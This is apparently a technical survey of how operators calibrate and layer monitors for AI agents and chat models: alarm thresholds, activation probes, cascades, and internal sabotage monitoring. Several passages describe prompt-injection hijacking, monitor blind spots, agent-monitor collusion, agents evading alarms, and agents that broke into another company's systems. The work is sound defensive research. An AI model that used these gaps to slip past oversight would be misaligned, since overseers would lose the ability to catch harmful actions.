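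The 10% setting had a different problem, which was too many false alarms. The text, last-token activation and joint monitors each raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms from the last-token monitor would have been about 0.17%. The test tasks therefore probably differed from the calibration tasks, even though both came from one benchmark and the same agent attempted them. False alarms were also uneven across tasks. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms were in the Slack tasks, where its rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

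The AgentDojo test had only 38 cases with an obeyed instruction, short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Two detections out of 38 are compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.6% to 17.8%. The result also depends on counting ten attempts as one case. When Gao recalibrated the text monitor for a single attempt per case, it caught 5 of 14 cases at the 5% setting without a false alarm, and the joint monitor caught 2. The same scores could therefore give quite different results for an agent that attempts each task only once.

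Gao concludes that none of the four settings supports a claim to a working alarm, but does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests use one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, AgentDojo covers a single kind of attack, and Gao had seen earlier results on MUP and LASR before this analysis. Gao also did not measure what reviews or blocked actions cost. No monitor reached the minimum recall of 80% that Gao required at both settings, but that minimum was a rule for this project, and another operator might accept less.

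An additional experiment on LASR confirmed that the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm. Gao trained the activation monitor to rank well only in the range of 0% to 10% false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where recall dropped from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao ran the experiment after seeing the test results, so it is a counterexample to choosing monitors by AUROC rather than a recommended training method.

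### How many harmless runs a threshold needs

ST-WebAgentBench has no thresholds in the table because Gao had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration. A 5% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence requires at least 59.

The strictest threshold that data can supply is the highest score among the m harmless calibration runs. Imagine the unknown score that exactly 5% of all harmless runs exceed. The threshold is too low only if every one of the m runs scored below that level. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so for independent runs the chance of this bad luck is 0.95ᵐ. Keeping it to at most 5% requires

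0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

With 58 runs the chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. By the same calculation, a 10% false-alarm rate requires at least 29 runs and a 1% rate requires at least 299. With fewer runs than required, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A recorded false-alarm rate of 0% would then mean only that the monitor had no threshold.

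With the minimum number of runs, the operator must set the threshold at the highest harmless score, which may exceed nearly all the harmful ones. More calibration data permits a lower threshold. With 100 harmless runs, the operator can use the second-highest score. That threshold is too low only if at most one of the 100 runs exceeded the 5% level. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 3.7%. Using the third-highest score would raise the probability above the 5% limit. With LASR's 372 calibration requests, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score.

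The runs have to be independent. Fifty-nine steps from three runs are not independent, and neither are 59 attempts at six tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to get similar scores. For the expense assistant, the company would need 59 unrelated harmless jobs, each scored by the monitor's highest value during that job. These jobs would also have to resemble future ones, and AgentDojo's 10% setting went wrong even with 100 calibration cases.

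### Certifying a policy that stops failing runs

Ruan and colleagues' system, which stops agents early to save tokens, has a more complicated alarm. It applies a separate threshold at each of the first six steps, and a run must pass all six checks, which the researchers call gates, to finish. If each gate stops 1% of successful runs, the six together could stop anywhere from 1%, if they all stop the same runs, to 6%, if they all stop different ones.

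Each gate therefore gets its own target for the share of successful runs it must let through, chosen from six values between 85% and 100%. For each target, the system uses calibration runs to find the lowest threshold that meets it with 95% confidence. The system then simulates all 46,656 combinations of targets for the six gates on runs from other tasks. It picks the combination that saves the most tokens, provided the share of successful runs passing every gate exceeds the overall target by two percentage points.

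Ruan and colleagues add the two extra points because the best of 46,656 combinations did well partly by luck. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, they repeated the whole procedure with 20 random divisions of the data. Without the margin, the share of successful runs that survived on the test data fell below the target in up to 12 of the 20 divisions, depending on the target. With the margin, this happened in at most 4. The reported token savings rely on this margin, which offers no formal guarantee.

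To certify the chosen policy's recall, the share of successful runs it lets finish, the operator freezes the policy and tests it on fresh runs. If the true recall is ρ, the chance that the policy lets all n fresh successful runs finish is ρⁿ. If they all finish, the operator can rule out any ρ for which this chance is below 5%. Certifying a recall of 98% therefore takes 149 successful runs, the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Certifying 99% takes 299. If the policy stops one successful run during the trial, certifying 98% takes 236.

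Only successful runs count towards these numbers, so certification takes more attempts with a weak agent. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 22% of its attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks, and at that rate 149 successes would take about 670 attempts. The formula also assumes independent runs, but Ruan and colleagues' main datasets have four or eight attempts per task. An operator who wants the guarantee to hold for new tasks should count only one run per task.

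Gao's threshold and this certificate use nearly the same mathematics but limit different kinds of false alarm. Gao's method chooses a threshold from harmless cases and limits how often harmless cases will trigger it. Ruan and colleagues' certificate tests a finished policy, with all its gates, and limits how often it will stop a run that would have succeeded. "98% recall" here means that the policy stops at most 2% of successful runs, not that it catches 98% of failures. A successful run may also be harmful. Neither guarantee covers how many bad runs the monitor will catch, and a policy that never stops anything would pass the certificate's test with enough data.

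Some calibration methods need less data but give a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits that hold on average over possible calibration sets from limits that hold for all but a small share of them. An operator has only one calibration set, and a limit that holds on average may not hold for that set. Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on a single gate with a target of letting 95% of successful runs through. The average method let through 93.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 94.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The stricter method let through 97.2% and 96.6%, but therefore stopped fewer failing runs.

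### Detecting a failure or warning of it

A monitor can rank runs well, meet its false-alarm limit and still raise the alarm too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues tested this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) on a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked all of these labels in the test data.

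The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm. They then counted how many of the looping responses that raised an alarm did so before the loop began. The table gives this share next to the AUROC.

| Monitor | Apertus 8B: AUROC | Apertus 8B: warned before | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: warned before | Mistral 7B: AUROC | Mistral 7B: warned before |
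|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 25% | 0.881 | 34% | 0.903 | 17% |
| Length limit reached | 0.999 | 0% | 0.999 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Low entropy | 0.997 | 11% | 0.966 | 12% | 0.993 | 8% |
| High logprobs | 0.996 | 13% | 0.969 | 10% | 0.992 | 5% |
| Repeated tokens | 0.998 | 27% | 0.998 | 36% | 0.997 | 20% |
| Probe on existing hidden states | 0.999 | 66% | 0.999 | 59% | 0.992 | 26% |
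| Probe with adapted layers | 0.999 | 70% | 0.998 | 66% | 0.994 | 31% |

A rule that checks only whether the response hit the length limit has a nearly perfect AUROC but can never give advance warning. Random alarms score about 0.9 because looping responses are longer, which gives an alarm more chances to go off. Entropy and logprobs separate looping from healthy responses almost perfectly, but they give advance warning less often than random alarms do, because a model becomes unusually confident only once it is copying its previous cycle. A repetition counter also can't detect a loop until the text repeats.

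The probes did better. The probe on existing hidden states typically gave its first alarm 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus and 137 tokens before it on Llama. On Mistral, the first alarm typically came 108 tokens after the loop started, so the probe was useful only for detection. The adapted version also trains small changes to the layers below the probe, which requires a second pass through those layers. It flagged more than twice as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the first probe did, but raised a timely first alarm in only slightly more responses.

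Some of this success may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after most healthy responses had already ended, so a probe would seem to predict them just by tracking how long the response had run. The probes also depended on familiar prompts and a generous false-alarm limit. On two sources of prompts left out of training, the simpler probe's rate of timely warnings fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. With a 1% false-alarm limit on the familiar prompts, no monitor warned ahead of more than half the loops in any model.

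Medicine has a similar problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.47 over those made before clinicians had begun to test for or treat sepsis. The model's predictions may have partly reflected the clinicians' suspicions.

The loop experiment covers only single responses. For agents, the value of an early warning depends on the failure. An alarm can stop a payment if it comes any time before the application runs the call, but to save tokens it has to come well before the end of the run. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a failure monitor that reads the events of an agent's run, reports a trade-off between how far ahead the monitor warned and how many failures it caught.

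### Difficulties common to every tier

A better signal lets the monitor catch more at the certified threshold, but the company still has to collect calibration data. The calculation that gives 59 harmless runs does not depend on where the score comes from, so it applies equally to a text monitor, an entropy score, a probe and a rule on sparse features.

Thresholds from every tier can also fail on new tasks. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor exceeded its 10% limit as badly as the monitors that used activations. Munigety's sparse features had the same problem to a lesser degree. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that its signals still worked in new conditions, though less well, but the false-alarm rate tripled. It therefore recommends recalibrating whenever conditions change, using successful runs, which are usually easier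 to collect than examples of rare failures.

Run length can make any of these signals look better than it is. *CURA* found that token logprobs did not predict failure once it accounted for run length, and a language model that judged single screenshots did no better than chance.

None of these calibration methods protects against an agent that tries to avoid the alarm, since its runs would no longer resemble the calibration data. All the recall figures in *CURA* come from an agent that was not trying to evade monitoring. The study repeats a 2025 recommendation never to train an agent against its own monitor, because such training would reward evasion.

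## How production systems layer monitors

Running a second large model on every request to a popular chat model could double a company's costs. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described a system that avoids this by having a probe check all the traffic and a language model check only a small share of it. Both systems are designed to detect users trying to misuse a chat model. The public accounts of how AI companies monitor their own agents, however, describe only language models that read transcripts.

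### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, their published error rates come from offline tests, and the probes monitor only the user's input, not the model's reply.

Security staff and students ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a probe can easily learn to flag a prompt's subject instead of its intent. The training set had 3,175 examples, all but 41 of them short prompts, and the researchers deliberately tested on different kinds of prompts. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. Other test sets contained harmless questions about past security incidents and conversations that became malicious only after several turns.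 The researchers also made very long prompts by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Earlier probe designs did badly on the long prompts, some by missing attacks and others by raising false alarms. The table gives results for seven monitors. The weighted error in the last column combines all the test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

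| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
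| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

MultiMax is the researchers' own design. It passes the hidden state at each token j through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, each with its own weights vₕ, and its score is

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Suppose a MultiMax probe has two heads, and a three-token prompt scores 0.2, 3.0 and −1.0 on one head and 1.5, −0.5 and 0.4 on the other. The probe adds the highest score from each head and gets 4.5. Accidental high scores probably explain why MultiMax flagged so many harmless long prompts.

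The probe the researchers selected for further tests combines attention with a maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest average. Because each average covers only ten tokens, a long prompt cannot dilute the signal, and a single odd token has less influence than it would on a plain maximum. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources to train.

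Flash still had a lower weighted error than any of the probes. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the window probe outperformed every language model, but that variant's error in their results table is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking also depends on the weights, and an operator who cared more about missed attacks might prefer the linear probe with a moving average, despite its many false alarms.

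### Two thresholds

The probe and the language model make different mistakes, and the cascade uses this to save money. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is at or above an upper one. It sends the prompt to the language model only when the score falls between the two thresholds, and the language model's classification is then final.

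Suppose six prompts, sorted from the lowest probe score to the highest, are harmless, harmless, attack, harmless, attack and attack. Running the language model on all of them takes six calls and produces one error, a false alarm on the first prompt. If the probe decides the two lowest and the two highest prompts and the language model decides the middle two, the cascade makes no errors and needs only two calls. Letting the probe decide the third prompt as well would save another call, but the probe would clear an attack because of its low score.

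Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds similarly. They start with the language model judging every prompt, then move prompts to the probe from either end of the ranking, each time choosing the end where skipping a language model call adds less error. An operator can reach a cost between those of two settings by randomly splitting traffic between them.

At one setting, the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade with Flash had a lower test loss than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the inference cost. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the one-fiftieth figure must come from a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash, or from sending prompts that are shorter than average.

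The error bars for most settings overlap, so the cascade's lead in accuracy over Flash may be chance. The researchers also chose the best settings using the test results, which they consider acceptable because only one quantity varies along the curve. The saving is much more certain, since a fiftyfold difference in cost is far too large for these problems to explain. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro worked less well than pairing it with the cheaper Flash at every cost, even though the researchers treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free. Attackers who adapt their requests to the monitor remained a weakness.

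### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. This version used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in the context of the request.

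In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the request and the reply together, then looked for ways to offset the added computation. The table compares four systems. A serious failure is a strategy that got past the system and drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic | Serious failures per million test queries |
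|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The system in the last row uses about an eighth as much compute as the one above it. In the system above, the small classifier needs about a third as much compute as the large one and runs on all traffic, while the large one runs on about 10% of it. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. In the last row's system, the probe uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, for a total of about 0.055 units.

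Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, because the classifier would still use the same amount.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The system scored live queries without acting on them, so the figure is the share it would have refused. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries and compares the rate with the first version's 0.38%, a fall of 87%. But the rate also includes any refusals that were warranted. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older kind of system, it refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the fall about a third. The cascade without a probe refused fewer queries than the final system.

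The tests also don't clearly show whether the probe made the system harder to defeat. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 queries. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The result still suggests that the eightfold saving did not noticeably weaken the system.

The probe reads every layer of the model and updates its score as the model writes, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each position t in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. If one position scores 4 and another −2, the first gets 99.8% of the weight,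 so the harmless opening hardly affects the loss. In a test on about 7,000 saved exchanges, the probe almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system does not discard the probe's score, as Google's cascade does. It combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

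If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.25, and with a threshold of zero the system would let the exchange through. If the classifier gave −1 instead, the result would be 0.65, and the system would refuse.

### Cascades, fusion and shared errors

Anthropic's system layers monitors through cascades and fusion. A cascade determines which monitors run, mainly to save compute. If the first monitor uses a small amount of compute, c₁, per case and escalates a share e of cases to a monitor that uses c₂, the average compute per case is c₁ + e × c₂. Fusion runs all of its monitors and combines their scores to get a better one.

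Shared errors affect cascades and fusion differently. Suppose each of two monitors alone catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the cascade below, the first monitor can only escalate a case to the second, so an alarm requires both to flag it. In the fusion, the operator averages the two scores and sets a new threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

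| Arrangement | Recall, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Recall, identical errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 81% | 0.25% | 90% | 5% |
| Fusion | 99% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

When the monitors' errors are independent, the cascade removes nearly all the false alarms but loses some attacks, because either monitor can miss one. An operator can recover most of them by lowering the first threshold, but this causes more escalations. Fusion gains the most from independent errors, because a high score from one monitor can make up for a low score from the other. When the errors are identical, fusion is no more accurate than a single monitor and costs twice as much. The cascade still saves money, but its second monitor no longer corrects the first one's errors.

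In practice, the errors will fall somewhere between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more of the saved attacks than combining the two text classifiers. They chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

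Fusion can only help with exchanges that reach it. In Anthropic's system, the classifier doesn't run on the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe clears, so an attack with a low probe score gets through even if the classifier would easily have caught it. Google's cascade has the same gap below its lower threshold. Above its upper threshold, nothing checks the probe's false alarms.

If the step that combines monitor scores is fitted on the same examples used to train the monitors, it will give too much weight to whichever monitor memorised those examples best. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* avoids this by dividing the training data into parts, with related cases kept together, then scoring each part with monitors trained on the others and fitting the combination to those scores. Even so, the joint monitor caught no more hijacked cases on AgentDojo than the text monitor alone.

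A cascade can work without hidden states. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filter for biological misuse uses a fast classifier to check whether the content concerns biology, and runs a second classifier that takes more compute only if it does. A deployer who rents a closed model could build such a cascade from text monitors alone.

### Sparse features in a live service

Rakuten, a Japanese online services company, runs the best-documented live service that uses sparse features. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in the messages users send to Rakuten's AI agents. The filter is meant to keep personal details from reaching outside model providers, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. Goodfire sells interpretability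 software and wrote the technical account with Rakuten staff, so that account is first-hand but not independent.

The filter uses a reader model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model and processes each message in pieces of at most 128 tokens. An autoencoder turns the hidden state at layer 12 into 32,768 features, and a small classifier labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal detail or as none. Using short pieces avoids the problem Google had with long inputs.

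Goodfire could not train on customers' personal data, so it trained the probes on synthetic examples. On real messages, the sparse probe detected more personal details than dense and attention probes did, whereas in earlier studies sparse probes did worse on unfamiliar data. Goodfire suggests possible reasons for the difference, including its smaller autoencoder, its labels for single tokens, and the presence of Japanese, which Llama supports poorly. On English text alone, the sparse probe had no advantage over the dense one.

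DeBERTa, a small text model fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the sparse probe at finding the exact boundaries of a detail, and better when finding half of it was enough. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better for some uses. It argues for the probe on the grounds that an operator who already runs the reader model can add a detector for something else with almost no extra computation, and without disturbing the existing ones.

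Goodfire also reports that the probe cost 10 to 500 times less than prompted language models of similar accuracy. When Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the details, its F1 score, which balances missed details against false alarms, was 51%, compared with 96% for the probe. Here too, only the probe had learned from labelled examples.

The account shows that a company can use sparse features in production even when it cannot read the main model's internals. However, the filter examines what users type. It would detect an account holder's name in an email, but it cannot determine whether the expense assistant should pay that person.

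### From one message to a whole run

Some of the production evidence should apply to agents. An agent's model computes hidden states the same way a chat model does, so a probe should take as little compute to run on it. In Google's tests, a probe trained mostly on short prompts could also find a short harmful request in a context far longer than most agent transcripts.

The accuracy figures are much less likely to carry over, because the attack in Google's long prompts was one explicit request surrounded by unrelated code. The expense assistant's transcript may contain no such request. Its payment call looks ordinary and is wrong only because the employee never asked for it. The multi-turn attacks are somewhat closer to an agent's run, since the intent emerges over several messages, and the selected probe missed 26% of them. Kramár and colleagues did not investigate whether their methods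 could flag a model's work partway through.

Anthropic's rates are also for single exchanges, but an agent may take fifty steps in a run. If each step independently had a 5.5% chance of escalation, 94% of harmless runs would go to the second stage at least once. A refusal rate of 0.05% per step would lead to a refusal in about 2.5% of runs. Real alarms cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but a cascade tuned on chats could still save much less computation on agents than it was reported to save on chats.

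### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents for their own research and programming, where the main worry is that the agent might sabotage the work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found published information about this kind of monitoring from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. At both companies, other AI models read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious activity, and people review some of what they flag. This monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first harmful action. The published information covers only transcript monitoring, though a company could also use probes on its internal agents without disclosing it.

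*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a frontier model reads the transcript, including the agent's reasoning. A further stage filters and summarises the model's alarms, and a small team examines tens of cases a week. Where the delay is known, a case reaches human review about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's voluntary reporting, the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The middle stage of this cascade chooses which flagged transcripts people see. If it chose at random, a real act of sabotage that had been flagged would almost certainly never reach a person, so the safety of the whole pipeline depends heavily on how well this stage chooses.

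Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors on transcripts with planted harmful actions, but the published tests do not cover the filters between the monitor and human reviewers. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often they pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. If the monitor flagged 95% of them and the filters kept 60% of those, reviewers would receive only 57%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only the obvious cases, this result is little evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

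Shared errors are a particular concern when the agent and its monitor are similar models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists collusion between them as a recognised risk. The monitor could also miss a harmful action without colluding, because a misleading document that convinces the agent it is allowed to delete a database could also convince a monitor built on the same model. A probe on the agent might not help either, because the probe in *The Agent Knew* initially failed when planted text convinced the agent that an action was authorised.

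Outsiders can check these pipelines, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that their findings may soon be out of date, because companies keep changing their monitoring as they deploy new agents. A thorough check can also be expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Their visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

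## Choosing tiers with the access at hand

A company with an expense assistant usually has a smaller budget and less access to the model than an AI developer, and it can't know in advance which monitor will work on its own runs. The safest approach is to start by monitoring the text of its runs and add another tier only after a test shows that it catches something the existing tiers miss.

### Setting the target and the baseline

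The company first has to define the event it wants to catch precisely enough that a reviewer could confirm it from the records. "The assistant sent a payment that no employee had requested" is precise enough, but "the assistant behaved suspiciously" is not. The company also has to decide what an alarm interrupts. It should count false alarms per payment if an alarm holds one payment for approval, and per run if an alarm stops the assistant. Review capacity limits the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 10,000 harmless runs a day and time to review 100 alarms, the limit is 1% per run.

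The next step is to find out which signals are available by sending real requests that lead to tool calls and inspecting the responses.

It then builds the best text monitor it can, since a weak one would make every other tier look useful. Ordinary code should check whatever it can, such as whether a payee is on the supplier list. For the rest, how a language model is prompted can matter more than which model is used. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) showed this with runs based on AgentDojo. Every run contained a planted instruction, which the agent carried out in some runs and refused in others. A monitor that judged the intent of the tasks in the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, because the planted text was the same in both groups. The same model, given the same context but told to rate only the agent's current action, had an AUROC of 0.985.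 It caught 99.7% of the hijacked runs with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

That limit is ten times what the company in the example can handle, and the monitoring model had also written the agents' side of the runs. Across a family of Qwen models, the AUROC of the action-based monitor also fell with model size, from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. In a separate test, most of the monitor models flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which an agent refused a request as soon as its harm became evident. The harmless runs that set the threshold should therefore include refusals.

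A company with labelled runs should also train a text classifier on them. In Raghav's tests, a word-frequency classifier nearly matched the probe when trained on the same steps.

### Testing whether a new tier helps

The company should compare monitors at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes for harmful prompts with a simple check of whether the model had refused to answer. At the refusal check's false-alarm rate, a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.809 caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, while the refusal check caught 32.1%. A score read from a later token had a lower AUROC, 0.779, but caught 43.9%.

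Much of that last gain came from a weakness in the baseline. The study recognised refusals by searching for listed phrases. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. A better text check would have recognised more refusals and closed part of the gap. The study used single prompts, but the same problem can easily arise with agents.

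A fair test also has to count the false alarms of the whole system. If either of two monitors can raise an alarm, their false-alarm rates may add up. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% per run, the company would have to hold each monitor to 0.5%, which takes at least 598 independent harmless runs for calibration instead of 299. It should then compare the pair with the text monitor alone, set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

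The number of target runs matters too, because two or three extra catches could easily be luck. Suppose the old and new systems disagree on six recorded attacks, and the new one is right every time. If neither were better, there would be only about a 3% chance of one of them being right on all six, so this is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

A tier that passes the test still needs upkeep, because a probe can become much less accurate when the model changes. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes for harmful replies on the assistant versions of two models, where they had AUROCs of 0.942 on Mistral and 1.000 on Llama. On the base versions, from before assistant training, the AUROCs were 0.717 and 0.700. Most updates change a model less than assistant training does, but the company would need to retest the probe after each one.

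### A daily budget

Prices for a text monitor are easy to find, so the company can work out its costs before building anything. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that go rogue at a labelled step, priced a monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini at $0.0003 per step. It also priced a cascade, whose cost per step is the cost of its first layer plus the language model's price multiplied by the share of steps escalated to it.

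If the company has 10,000 runs a day with 20 steps each, checking all 200,000 steps with the language model costs $60 a day. If a first layer sends on only 8% of the steps, the language model costs $4.80 a day, plus whatever the first layer costs. The 8% is an assumption borrowed from one setting of Google's cascade for chat prompts. Felicia and colleagues measured an escalation rate of 25.8%, which would raise the language model's cost to $15.48 a day. Their first layer was a set of 847 search patterns that cost nothing to run, so their results do not show how well a probe would work as the first layer.

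Review can cost far more than running the models. The table assumes that nearly all runs are harmless and that a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each alarm, so each alarm costs $5 to review. The recall and false-alarm rates come from Felicia and colleagues, who tested the monitors on 108 rogue and 108 harmless runs.

| Monitor | Rogue runs caught | Model cost per day | False alarms per day | Review cost per day |
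|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini on every step | 95.4% | $60 | 560 | $2,800 |
| o4-mini on every step | 88% | $80 | 90 | $450 |
| Claude Opus 4 on every step | 93% | $3,000 | 560 | $2,800 |
| Search patterns, then GPT-4.1 mini | 75.9% | $15.48 | 4,440 | $22,200 |

The cascade saves about $45 a day on the language model and adds more than $19,000 in review. Review costs rise because a strong match to the search patterns can raise an alarm by itself, and the patterns match a lot of harmless code. If the first layer could only clear a step or escalate it, every alarm would require a flag from the language model, and false alarms could not exceed the 5.6% of runs that the language model flags when used alone. The cascade would still miss any attack that the first layer cleared.

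These false-alarm rates are rough. The 0.9% for o4-mini comes from one false alarm in 108 harmless runs. On a larger set of runs from the same benchmark, the GPT-4.1 mini monitor flagged 36.4% of harmless runs, compared with 5.6% here. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to unusually difficult harmless runs in the larger set. Language models wrote all the runs in both sets, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on a budget like this.

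Assuming a flat price per step can also underestimate the bill. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole run at every step, its cost grows with the square of the run's length. With 20 steps of 500 tokens, reading each step once takes 10,000 tokens, while rereading everything takes 105,000. If the $0.0003 covered only reading one step, the daily bill would rise from $60 to $630, less any discount for text the service has already processed. Showing the monitor only the last few steps limits the cost. Felicia and colleagues found that five preceding steps gave slightly better timing than the full history, but the monitor would then not see an email that planted an instruction ten steps earlier.

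Engineering costs can also use up the saving from a cascade. Suppose an engineer who costs $800 a day takes ten days to build a first layer and spends one day a month maintaining it, for a total of $17,600 in the first year. Sending 8% of steps to the language model instead of all of them saves $55.20 a day, or about $20,100 a year, so the company ends the first year only about $2,500 ahead. With ten times as many runs, the saving would be ten times as large, while the engineering cost would be about the same. Large providers therefore have a much stronger reason to build a cheap first layer than this company does.

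### A closed service without logprobs

A company that rents a closed agent and gets no logprobs can use code checks, a language model that reads the transcript, and a classifier trained on its own labelled runs. It can also train a probe on the hidden states of a reader model.

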